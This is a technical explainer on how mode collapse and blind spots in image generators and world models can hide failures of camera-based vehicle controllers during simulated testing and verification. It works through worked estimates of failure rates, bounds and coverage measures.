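# Mode collapse and generator blind spots that hide controller failures

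## Testing a camera-based controller with generated images

A camera-based controller is a neural network, sometimes followed by a simple steering law, that turns camera images into actions such as a steering angle or a braking command. Researchers have built such controllers for cars, drones and taxiing aircraft. Before a controller goes into service, engineers want to know where it fails. Real-world tests can be dangerous during development (Corso, Moss and colleagues, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, 2020), and the worst situations are rare, so much of the testing happens in simulation. Some of the simulated images now come from a generator, a learned model that produces images in place of the camera. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use generative AI to test driving systems and finds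 a clear upward trend in publications.

A controller can fail in such a test only under conditions that the generator can produce. Suppose a car drives west on a winter afternoon, with the sun just above the road and a truck stopped ahead. If the generator never produces a low sun, the test cannot show how the car would respond. Song and colleagues cite a roughly similar real incident, in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky.

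### The closed loop

Reduce the car to two numbers, its distance to the truck and its speed. Together they make up the state, *s*. At every time step the camera produces an image, the controller turns the image into a braking command, and the command changes the speed and hence the distance. The next image comes from the new state. In symbols:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; C(h(s_t, \xi))\big)$$

Here *h* is the camera, *C* is the controller, *f* is the physics of the vehicle, and ξ is whatever else affects the picture, such as the height of the sun. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop without ξ. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes ξ, with lighting and weather as examples.

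A test that runs this equation forward is a closed-loop test. Each action changes the next image, so errors can build up. Glare around the truck might lead the network to overestimate the distance. The car then brakes too gently and reaches the next step closer and faster than it should. The truck may soon fill enough of the frame to block the sun, so that the estimate recovers and the car stops in time, but this may not happen. The size of the first error alone does not determine whether the car stops in time. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives the example of a fast drone, for which the same vision error can be catastrophic near a wall and much less serious in an empty hallway.

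Scores on single recorded images are therefore a weak guide to safety. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between offline scores and closed-loop performance in recent driving models. Replaying a recorded drive does not close the gap, because the recording contains only the views along the original driver's path. If the controller brakes earlier or steers wider than the original driver did, the test needs images that were never recorded.

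### A generator in place of the camera

Ideally a tester would check the controller on every plausible image at every state. The states are easy to specify as ranges of distance and speed, but the images are not, because no interpretable equation maps a physical state to a camera image, as Geng and colleagues observe. There are also too many possible arrays of pixels to try them all. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has 2<sup>1024</sup> possible versions, about 10<sup>308</sup>, and almost all of them are noise. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call this the semantic manifold problem: the images that are meaningful for the task occupy a tiny portion of the space of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for its border.

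One way to avoid the problem is to slightly alter the pixels of recorded images. This finds weaknesses to noise, but Riccio and Tonella note that small changes may never produce images that differ much from the originals. For example, adding a little noise to a midday frame does not change the time of day it shows.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which studied a taxiing aircraft. They trained a generator *g*(*s*, *z*) that turns a state *s* and a latent code *z* into an image. The latent code is a short vector of numbers that selects one of the many possible images for that state. For the car, *s* would fix how large the truck appears, and one coordinate of *z* might move the sun up and down. They then fed the generator's output into the controller, giving a combined network *C*(*g*(*s*,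 *z*)) that outputs an estimate or a command. Its input was two numbers for the state and two for the latent code instead of 128 pixels, and a four-dimensional space is small enough to search or to analyse formally.

The coordinates of the latent code *z* mean different things in different designs. In an ordinary generator they have no direct physical meaning, so a range of codes doesn't correspond to a clear range of weather or light. Akinwande and colleagues therefore tie each coordinate to a physical quantity. Geng and colleagues leave out the latent code, which makes the analysis tighter but yields exactly one image per state, so the truck at forty metres always appears under the same sky.

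Geng and colleagues argue that a generated image should be judged by whether the controller gives the same command for it as for the real image, so the generator need not copy the camera pixel for pixel. A wrongly drawn hedge may be harmless, but a slight error in the glow around the truck's edge may decide whether the car brakes.

### What falsification and verification deliver

Falsification is a search for inputs or conditions that make the controller violate its safety requirement. The tester picks a starting state and latent codes, runs the control loop with the generator in place of the camera, and checks whether the car hits the truck. More sophisticated search methods exist, but Akinwande and colleagues found most failing runs in their experiments by uniform random sampling. Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from the related tasks of finding the most likely failure and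 estimating the probability of failure.

A successful search produces a starting state and a sequence of images that lead to a crash. An engineer can look at the images and notice a possible cause, such as the sun. The engineer still has to check the example, because a generated frame may contain a smear that no real camera would record. Chakraborty and Bansal say that failures found this way are only as accurate as the model of the images. If the search finds no crash, the engineer learns only that the runs it tried ended safely.

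Formal verification covers all the runs in a region at once. The verifier divides the starting states into small cells. For each cell it computes bounds on every image the generator can produce from those states with any permitted latent code, then on every command the controller can give for those images, then on every state the car can reach next, and so on to the end of the time window. The bounds may be too wide but never too narrow. Geng and colleagues distinguish three verdicts:

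- *Satisfying*: even the worst case within the bounds meets the requirement.
- *Violating*: even the best case breaks it.
- *Unknown*: the bounds straddle the line, either because the cell contains both safe and unsafe starts or because the bounds are loose.

A satisfying verdict is a proof that covers only the images in the set {*g*(*s*, *z*) : *z* ∈ *Z*}, where *Z* is the permitted range of latent codes. Akinwande and colleagues let *z* vary independently at every step, so a proof in their scheme covers even lighting that changes abruptly between frames. But the set may leave out real images, because no code in *Z* produces them. Katz and colleagues state the same restriction for their aircraft, and they measured how closely the generator could reproduce their training images because the guarantee depends on it.

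### GANs, diffusion models and world models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a random latent code into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator to make the discriminator err. A conditional GAN, the type that Katz and colleagues used, also gives both networks the state. Testing uses only the trained generator. Because its latent space is small, testers can move through it and look for patterns in the errors. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) applies this approach to image recognition.

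A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Engineers train it by adding different amounts of noise to real images and fitting a network to remove that noise. The starting noise determines the image, so it serves as a latent code, although it has as many numbers as the image or the compressed version on which the model operates. A text prompt can also steer the process, so a tester can ask for "late afternoon, sun ahead".

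A world model predicts future frames from the current frame and a chosen action. Many current world models use diffusion models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a typical loop. The driving network chooses an action, a simulator updates the positions of the car and surrounding traffic, and the world model generates the next camera frames, using a text prompt to set the lighting and weather. *X-World 1.6* (2026) uses a similar loop to check whether a known failure recurs. Because the world model builds on its own earlier output, it too moves further from any recorded data as the drive continues, a difficulty that *HelloWorld* (2026) calls central to this kind of simulation. Geng and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues also use the term "world model", but their models turn a state into a single image and keep no memory of earlier frames.

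### How a blind spot arises

A mode is a distinct group of similar images in the real data, such as frames with the sun low in the lens. Mode collapse is a generator's failure to produce some of the modes in its training data. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) defines it for tabular data as the existence of an event *A* with P<sub>data</sub>(*A*) > 0 and P<sub>G</sub>(*A*) ≈ 0, and the definition also holds for images. If *A* is low sun, for example, the data contain it but the generator almost never produces it.

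*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the loss of whole modes from a subtler loss within a mode, where many latent codes produce nearly the same image. A generator with the subtler fault might readily produce images with a low sun, but always show the same pale sun at the same height above the same stretch of road.

"Blind spot" is the wider term, covering any real condition or outcome that the generator never produces, produces too rarely or produces incorrectly, whatever the cause. The cause can lie in five places, and the right repair depends on which.

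**No camera recorded the condition.** If the test fleet drove only around midday, the training data contain no low sun, and neither would a perfect copy of them. Dangerous events are especially likely to be missing. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives three reasons: they are rare on public roads, nobody can stage them at scale without unacceptable risk, and the drivers who collect the data usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash.

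Mode collapse can stop a generator from producing images with low sun even when the training recordings contain it. GANs have long been prone to this. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how their training can concentrate on a few high-quality modes and silently drop others. A tester may not notice the loss, since the remaining images may look excellent.

Between recording the data and finishing the test, engineers can accidentally remove rare conditions through choices made for other reasons. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* discarded clips with visual artefacts such as chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens can leave around bright edges. This is sensible for picture quality, but a real camera's lens can produce the same fringes, and a filter of this type might well discard lens flare too. Katz and colleagues cut off the ends of the latent range after training because images there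 often had flaws. Their measurements showed little loss, but the same cut in another generator could remove the only codes that lead to glare.

Diffusion models can also lose variety after training. To make images follow a prompt more closely, most users apply guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt at each denoising step. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that guidance magnifies the features linked to the prompt and also pulls the output towards the image generated from zero noise. They also derive a limit on this pull. A prompt for low sun will therefore probably produce more spectacular suns with less variety among them.

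**A world model can generate the right condition but the wrong consequence**, because it generates what happens next as well as the scene itself. The frames may show the low sun, the glare and the truck, and then show the car implausibly getting past. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* traces such endings to the training data, in which almost every risky encounter ends safely. In its tests, two existing world models were given footage from just before real collisions and often generated a future without one. A tester who checked only that low sun appeared would miss this error.

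**A validity filter rejected the image.** Testers often place an automatic check between the generator and the controller to remove meaningless images. Riccio and Tonella compared two such checks with human judgement on image-recognition tasks. Both measure how well a network trained on the original data can reconstruct the new image, so they favor images that resemble the training set. They rejected many handwritten digits that people could read easily, in large part because the background was no longer perfectly black. A filter built on midday driving could similarly reject a frame half white with glare, so the controller would never be tested on that frame even though the generator had produced it.

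### Missed failures and false confidence

A test can also find no failures because the search missed one that the generator could have shown. For example, a latent code might put the sun right behind the truck, but none of ten thousand runs sampled it. Chakraborty and Bansal note that falsification is slow and struggles with rare failures. More computing time or a better search method can fix this kind of miss, but not a blind spot, because the search cannot reach the failing image.

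An engineer with one real photograph of low sun can often tell whether the search or the generator is at fault by looking for the state and latent code whose image is closest to the photograph, as Katz and colleagues did with their training images. The search is at fault if a close match exists and passes the filter, and the generator is at fault if there is no close match. Closeness in pixels is an imperfect guide because, as Geng and colleagues explain, the controller can issue different commands for two similar pictures. A matching still image also doesn't show whether a world model would go on to generate the crash.

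Blind spots and missed failures can give people false confidence, which is belief in safety beyond what the tested images support. A test can support the claim "the car stopped in time in every run we tried", and a proof can support "the car stops in time for every image this generator can make". The claim "the car stops in time" needs a further premise, that the generated images cover what the real camera will record. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera it replaces. A tester who forgets that premise has false confidence even if the car would have braked for the truck, because the test gave no evidence about whether it would.

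## What a clean test result means when the generator is incomplete

We can state mathematically the premise that the generated images cover what the real camera will record, and calculate what happens when it is false. The derivations hold for any generator and any controller, so they do not depend on the results of one experiment. However, they require quantities that a tester often does not know, such as how often glare occurs.

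### The images behind a proof

Akinwande and colleagues count the real system as safe if it meets its requirement under every condition in a set Ξ, which covers lighting and weather. Their proof covers only *g*(*s*, *Z*), the images that the generator can make at state *s* with the permitted latent codes *Z*. With *h* again standing for the camera, the proof carries over to the real car if

$$h(s, \Xi) \subseteq g(s, Z) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ the car can reach,}$$

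that is, if every picture the camera could take at a state is also one that the generator can make there. If low sun is missing from *g*(*s*, *Z*), the proof may contain no error and the car may still hit the truck.

Real images almost never match a generator's outputs exactly. The runway generator of Katz and colleagues has only four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional pixel space, and a trace of sensor noise is enough to move a real image off that surface. Katz and colleagues accept this and count a training image as covered when some generated image lies within a chosen distance *r* of it. A tester could build the same tolerance into the proof. If a shift of up to *r* in pixel space never changes the command by more than *Lr*, the verifier can widen each range of commands by *Lr*, and the result then holds for every real image within *r*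 of a generated one for the same state. For many networks *L* is large, so the widened ranges may be too wide to prove anything. A frame half white with glare would probably lie farther than any useful *r* from every generated image.

Enlarging *Z* does not reliably fill the generator's gaps. Geng and colleagues note that when latent codes have no physical meaning, testers must choose wide limits for them, and the generator then produces far more images than the real camera would. In their comparison, the computed safety margins for a conditional GAN spanned intervals 1.9 to 69 times as wide as those for their own generator without a latent code. The extra images make the results less precise, and they may not include the missing ones. For example, a wide range of codes can produce thousands of images with smeared hedges but none with a low sun.

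### Checking a failure on real images

To report a failure is to claim that the controller goes wrong on at least one image, and a tester can check that claim without trusting the generator. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, looked for such failures in image classifiers. They used a text-to-image model to generate photographs of a given object and collected the ones that a classifier got wrong. A second model captioned these, and they generated more images from the captions to see whether the failure rate rose. With one caption, which placed a fly on a flower, the classifier mistook 0.72% of the generated flies for bees, about 500 times the rate for generated flies in general.

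The next test used real photographs from Google Image Search. The classifier mistook none of 30 photographs of flies for bees, but it made that mistake on two of 30 photographs of flies on flowers. For crayfish, adding a net raised the number mistaken for a chain-link fence from none to four. These counts are small, but each error occurred on a real photograph, so its validity does not depend on the generator.

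A clean result is a claim about all images, so a single photograph that the controller handles correctly cannot confirm it. Wiles and colleagues therefore say that their method can demonstrate failures but cannot prove that there are none. They give the example of a real training photograph that shows a lawnmower falling from the sky. A generator asked for a realistic lawnmower might almost never produce such an image.

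Their figures also suggest how large the gap can be. On real test photographs, the classifier failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. On generated pictures of the same animals, it failed on 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93%. Wiles and colleagues tentatively suggest that the generator's pictures are more typical than the photographs people take. Some of the difference may also come from cluttered or wrongly labelled photographs in the real set. Still, a tester who had only the generated cats would have underestimated the error rate on the real photographs by a factor of more than 100.

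### Splitting the failure rate

Let *x* stand for one whole drive, with its starting state, its conditions and all its images. For a fixed controller, real driving gives a probability distribution *p* over drives, and the generator gives another, *q*. Let *F* be the drives that end in failure and *S* the drives that *q* can produce. (Two drives count as the same here if they differ only in trifles such as pixel noise. Otherwise *S* would contain hardly any real drives at all.) The real failure rate then splits into two parts:

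$$p(F) = p(F \cap S) + p(F \setminus S)$$

Generated drives give information about failures inside *S* but none about *p*(*F* \ *S*), the rate of real failures that the generator can never show. Two controllers that behave identically inside *S* will get the same result on every possible test with this generator, even if one copes with every drive outside *S* and the other crashes on all of them.

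Suppose glare occurs on 0.5% of real drives, and the controller fails on 40% of those drives but never fails without glare. The true failure rate is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. Suppose also that the generator is perfect except that it never produces glare. All the failures then lie outside *S*.

A tester runs 30,000 generated drives and sees no failure. If the failure rate were *b*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent drives would be (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *b* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, which is 0.01% here, or one-twentieth of the true rate. The bound is correct for the failure rate under *q*, which is zero, but the tester needs a bound on the true rate. Ten times as many clean drives would only move the bound further from the true rate, to 0.001%, which is 200 times too low.

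A generator that produces glare too rarely is a milder case. Say that glare appears at one hundredth of its real rate, in 0.005% of generated drives. A test of 10,000 drives then contains 0.2 failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 18%. In roughly three tests out of five, glare does not appear at all. Four testers in five would report a clean result with an upper bound of 0.03%, about a seventh of the true rate. More drives do help here, though the number is large:

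| Source of the drives | Share with glare | Failure rate | Drives needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driving | 0.5% | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Real driving, glare only | 100% | 40% | 6 |
| Generator with glare at 1/100 of its real rate | 0.005% | 0.002% | about 150,000 |
| Generator without glare | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The six drives are striking, but they presuppose that somebody already suspects glare.

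### Reweighting the generated drives

A tester who knows that the generator gets the proportions wrong might try to correct them afterwards. Importance weighting does this by counting each generated drive *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) times, so that a drive the generator makes too rarely counts for more. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \int_S \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = p(F \cap S),$$

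where **1**<sub>*F*</sub>(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The integral runs over *S* alone, because a drive that never appears never receives a weight. Weighting therefore recovers the failures inside *S* and nothing else. For the generator without glare, the weighted failure rate is zero, just like the unweighted one.

With exact weights, testers could at least detect that the generator is incomplete, because the weights would average *p*(*S*), which is 99.5% in the example, instead of 100%. In practice testers often know the weights only up to a constant factor and rescale them to average one. Rescaling hides the shortfall, and the estimate becomes the failure rate among drives in *S*.

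When the generator produces glare too rarely, the weighted estimate is correct on average but varies widely between tests. Every glare drive now has weight 100. After 10,000 drives, the weighted estimate is zero in 82% of tests and at least 1%, five times the true failure rate, in the rest. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. It helps when the generator produces the dangerous condition too often. If half of the generated drives had glare, each of those drives would have a weight of 0.01, and 10,000 drives would give the failure rate with a standard error of about 2% of its true value.

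All this assumes that the tester knows *p*(*x*), but nobody can write down the probability of each image in a real drive. Testers can sometimes estimate a rough weight for a named condition. Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 crayfish in 10,000 turns blue, but 9 of the 100 generated images they inspected showed a blue one, so each blue crayfish should get a weight of about 1/900. Testers might similarly use a fleet's clocks and maps to estimate how often its cars face a low sun, but they can't correct for a condition that nobody thought to list.

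### A bound with a floor

There is an upper bound on the real failure rate that stays valid even when the generator misses a condition. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to the same set of drives:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \sup_A \, |p(A) - q(A)|$$

The failures *F* are one such set, so *p*(*F*) − *q*(*F*) can be no larger than this distance, and

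$$p(F) \le q(F) + \mathrm{TV}(p, q).$$

Now let *A* be a condition with real probability *e* that the generator never produces. The probabilities of *A* under *p* and *q* differ by *e*, so TV(*p*, *q*) is at least *e*, and the bound cannot fall below *e* however many clean drives the tester adds. With glare missing, the bound stops at 0.5%, while the true rate is 0.2%. The bound is higher because it must cover the case where the controller fails on every glare drive, which drives without glare cannot rule out.

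Total variation distance barely distinguishes a condition the generator never produces from one it produces too rarely. If the generator produces glare at a hundredth of its real rate, the distance is still at least 0.495%, although enough testing could now find the failure. A bound on the ratio of real to generated probability does distinguish the two cases. If no drive is more than *k* times as likely in reality as under the generator, then *p*(*F*) ≤ *k* · *q*(*F*). With *k* = 100, a clean run of 30,000 drives limits the real failure rate to 1%, and more clean drives lower that limit further. If the generator never produces a condition that occurs in reality, *k* is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

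Learning theory has a close relative of the total variation bound. Tian (2024) gives one for a classifier that learns from one population and then serves another. It adds twice the total variation distance to a sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and to a term for inputs that call for different answers in the two populations. World models have a counterpart to those differing answers, since a generated scene can be right and its ending wrong. Let *x* now describe only the scene, let *F* be the scenes that really end in failure, and let *F̂* be the scenes for which the world model generates a failure. Then

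$$p(F) \le q(\hat F) + \mathrm{TV}(p, q) + p(F \setminus \hat F).$$

The last quantity is the rate of real failures that the world model would turn into safe endings. Running more generated drives improves the estimate of *q*(*F̂*) but does not change the rest of the sum.

Testers also have no general way to measure total variation accurately from a finite sample of images, so theorists often use a narrower distance that counts only the differences some family of classifiers can detect. For a controller, the natural choice is to compare commands, as Geng and colleagues do when they judge a generated image by the command it elicits. The bound still holds if total variation is measured over the starting state and the sequence of commands, because together they determine whether the car crashes. In the glare example, the bound's floor could then drop from 0.5% to the true 0.2%, because glare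 drives that the controller handles normally would no longer count as a difference. But testers can learn this only by running the controller on real images with glare.

### Estimating what has not appeared

A tester might try to estimate how much is missing from the generated drives with Good–Turing estimation. The tester sorts *n* drives into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once, *N*<sub>1</sub>. The ratio *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n* estimates the probability that the next generated drive will be of a new kind.

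If we set aside one of the *n* samples at random, its kind is absent from the others exactly when that kind occurs once in the full collection. This happens with probability *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. When *n* is large, a fresh draw should be of a new kind with about the same probability.

Suppose the tester sorts 10,000 generated drives by road, weather, traffic and height of the sun, and finds twelve combinations that occur exactly once. The estimated unseen share is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. This is the share of the generator's own output that has yet to appear, because the fresh draw in the argument comes from the generator. The estimate helps a tester decide whether to keep sampling, but it doesn't take into account how often anything the generator leaves out occurs in real driving. After enough drives from a generator that can't produce glare, every kind of drive it can make will have appeared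 at least twice, and the estimate will fall to zero while 0.5% of real drives remain uncovered.

Mode collapse even improves the score. A generator that can make only one picture has an estimated unseen share of zero after two samples.

A tester needs samples from *p* to estimate what it contains. Applied to recordings of real drives, the same formula estimates how much of real driving is missing from the recordings. The tester can also collect a fresh set of real drives and count those of a kind that never appeared among the generated drives. In the example, about 600 real drives give a 95% chance of including one with glare. That is fewer than the 1,500 needed to see a failure, and the controller does not have to drive in any of them. The check depends on how the drives are sorted. If the only categories are "sunny" and "cloudy", the glare drive is sorted under "sunny" and counted as covered.

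### Bounds that use real images

A tester who has real images can also bound the difference between the controller's behavior in the real loop and its behavior in a loop that uses a generator instead. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) develops such a method for a related problem. It approximates an image-based controller with small networks that read the state directly, verifies those networks, and bounds the gap between the two closed loops. It measures the gap in trajectories or commands rather than in pixels. The procedure would work much the same way with a generator as the substitute. The paper mentions a statistical bound of this sort as future work for its own method.

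The trajectory version goes as follows. Start the real system and the substitute from the same randomly chosen state, run both, and record the greatest distance between the two trajectories at any step. Repeat this *k* times, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and take the one at rank

$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

A further run, drawn in the same way, stays within that distance with probability at least 1 − α. This technique, called conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, because if all *k* + 1 runs are independent draws from one distribution, the new run is equally likely to take any rank among them. The last step is to widen the substitute's verified bounds by the chosen distance and check that they still meet the requirement.

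*Bridging Dimensions* uses 60 runs for each region of starting states and sets α at 5%, which selects the 58th smallest distance. It tests the method on three simulated tasks: a pendulum, a car climbing out of a valley and a pole balancing on a cart. Of the cells that the trajectory version labelled safe, 96% to 100% were safe when simulated directly, against a target of 95%. But even with several small networks, the method identified only 72% to 79% of the truly safe cells.

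However, a 95% bound can hold even if every glare drive exceeds the chosen distance. It allows 5% of drives to exceed that distance, and glare drives make up only 0.5% of drives in the example. About three in four samples of 60 drives would contain no glare. Lowering α to 0.2%, the true failure rate, requires at least 499 real drives, because with fewer the rank given by the formula is higher than *k* and the bound becomes infinite. Lowering α to 0.01%, the figure that 30,000 clean generated drives seemed to establish, requires at least 9,999 real drives.

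These numbers are also valid only if the real drives come from the same distribution as the car's later drives. *Bridging Dimensions* lists independent sampling from a fixed distribution among its limitations. In its setup, the images would be collected in a controlled test facility, and the camera is treated as producing exactly one image per state. A bound calibrated at midday on a test track is guaranteed only for midday on that track. If the test fleet never drives into a low sun, the measured gap can stay small over any number of runs, and the resulting bound will be correct for the conditions tested but won't apply to a winter afternoon.

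Similar bounds exist for motion. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a bound, which holds with a stated probability, on how far a simulator's average next state can be from the real one for each state and control input. Running the simulator more times tightens one part of that bound. But a simulator can model the car's braking accurately even if the generator never produces a scene with the sun in it.

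Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) deal directly with a change of distribution in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They run the system in one environment, divide the states into cells, and record how often the vision network's estimate is off by each amount in each cell. Because the sample is finite, they put a confidence interval around each frequency. A model checker, a program that works through the possible behaviours of a system, then computes the lowest probability of a safe run consistent with those intervals. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

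The guarantee can be checked in a new environment by collecting new runs there and using Bayesian updating to compute the probability that the new error frequencies lie inside the old intervals. This could show that a guarantee based on midday driving does not extend to winter afternoons, but only after somebody has recorded runs on winter afternoons.

The calculation gives each cell a score, and these scores must then be combined into one number. Taking the minimum is cautious, and Peper and colleagues' formal theorem covers their most conservative version. But a cell with few new data points gets a low score even if nothing is wrong there, so in practice they prefer the median, which they describe as reflecting at least half of the states. Glare from a low sun behind a truck might disturb the estimates in only a few cells. The median could then stay high while those cells score close to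 zero, so a tester worried about glare would have to check each cell's score.

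## How generators lose rare images, and how the loss is measured

The calculations so far have assumed a generator that leaves out glare. To learn how generators lose such images, researchers have studied generators without a controller attached. These experiments cannot show whether a car would crash, but they make it easier to isolate why images are missing.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

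Suppose a condition occurs on 1 drive in 10,000, and a fleet records 10,000 independent drives. The probability that none of them contains the condition is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%.$$

Another 37% of such fleets would record it on exactly one drive, so the generator would get many frames of the same sun above the same road. A fleet needs about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of recording the condition at least once. Real fleets probably do worse because the same cars cover the same streets in the same months, so their drives are not independent.

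In *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE*, Li, Zhang and Malik (2018) judged Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street photographs, unsuitable for training a generator of varied street scenes because most of its images show similar weather and time of day. For their main experiments, they used images from the video game GTA-5 instead.

### The cost of leaving out a mode

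A generator learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the training data. Whether it keeps a rare mode depends partly on how much the loss rises when the mode is missing.

In the original GAN design, if the discriminator is as good as it can be, training the generator amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real distribution *P* and the generated distribution *Q*:

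$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

KL(*P* ‖ *M*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(*P*/*M*) over images drawn from *P*. Now let the generator be perfect except that it leaves out a mode with share *e* and makes all other images slightly more often to compensate. Inside the missing mode, *P* is exactly twice *M*, which contributes ½ *e* ln 2. Everywhere else *P* is slightly below *M* and *Q* slightly above it, and the two contributions cancel except for terms of order *e*². So

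$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) \approx \tfrac12\, e \ln 2 \approx 0.35\,e.$$

If glare appears in 0.5% of real images and a generator never produces it, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated images is 0.0017, out of a maximum of ln 2, or 0.69. An ideal discriminator given equal numbers of real and generated images would classify only 50.25% of them correctly. If brightness follows a normal distribution, making every image 0.12 standard deviations too dark raises the divergence about as much as omitting glare.

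The generator also gets no direct feedback on images it never makes. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified GAN whose discriminator judges each image by its nearest neighbour. Training moves each generated image towards the closest real one, so a real image that is not the closest to any generated image has no effect. Their own method instead starts from each real image, finds the nearest of several generated images and moves that one closer, so every real image has some influence.

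Training by maximum likelihood minimises KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) over real images. This divergence is infinite if the generator gives glare zero probability. If the generator produces glare at a hundredth of its real rate, the divergence is 0.018, about 11 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the same generator. Li and colleagues conclude that maximising likelihood never leads to mode collapse. That seems right for a model flexible enough to fit its data, but a less flexible one can give glare some probability by spreading its output widely, without ever producing a convincing image of a low sun.

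Diffusion training is closer to maximum likelihood than to GAN training. The loss is the average squared error in removing noise from real images, so every glare image in the data contributes to it. But the penalty for denoising an image badly is finite, and glare images make up only 0.5% of the data, so denoising them badly raises the loss only a little.

Diffusion models can also lose variety within a mode. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025) worked out mathematically what a very small, two-layer diffusion model learns to generate. The model learned both clusters when the target was two well-separated clusters, but its output varied far less than the target when the target had the same pattern of variation as handwritten sevens. They trace this to one trained number that controls how much of the noisy input passes straight through the network.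 Real images tend to vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many, and training on such data makes that number small. They suggest fixing the number at a larger value instead of training it, and show that retraining the model on its own output reduces the variation further.

They compare the effect to mode collapse. No mode disappears, but the result can be much the same for a tester. If the height of the sun follows a normal distribution and the generated standard deviation is 20% too small, images with the sun more than three real standard deviations below its average height appear about one-fifteenth as often as they should. Large image generators have very different architectures, so the theory shows only one way variety can shrink.

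### Losses after training

A generator that has learned a rare mode may still stop producing it because of how engineers sample from it or speed it up.

Latent truncation, which Katz and colleagues used to avoid flawed images, restricts sampling to the central part of the latent space. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, measured its effect on a GAN that generates bedrooms. Moderate truncation improved realism and the average coverage of real photographs. Stronger truncation improved realism further but reduced coverage, leaving many real photographs with no similar generated image. The initial gain in coverage came from crowded regions of the data, where barely covered photographs became fully covered. A tester who tuned truncation by average coverage alone might therefore miss a loss in sparser regions.

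Guidance, which exaggerates the influence of a prompt or class label, has a similar effect. *CADMA* (2026) compares generators by pairing real photographs with similar generated images, using each image at most once. A real photograph can be paired, have similar generated images that are all already paired, or have no similar generated images. The last column below covers generated images that resemble real ones but are left unpaired. All figures are percentages of the real photographs, and the share with no similar generated images is 100% minus the two columns before it.

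| Generator | Real images | Paired | Similar images all taken | None nearby | Surplus generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (GAN, 2019) | ImageNet | 46.1 | 18.0 | 35.9 | 11.3 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN, 2022) | ImageNet | 57.1 | 22.0 | 20.9 | 5.7 |
| DiT-XL-2 (diffusion, 2023), guidance 1.5 | ImageNet | 78.6 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| DiT-XL-2, guidance 4.0 | ImageNet | 82.6 | 3.5 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| iDDPM (diffusion, 2021) | Bedrooms | 53.0 | 20.1 | 26.9 | 2.8 |
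| Consistency model (few-step, 2023) | Bedrooms | 28.8 | 28.2 | 43.0 | 26.8 |

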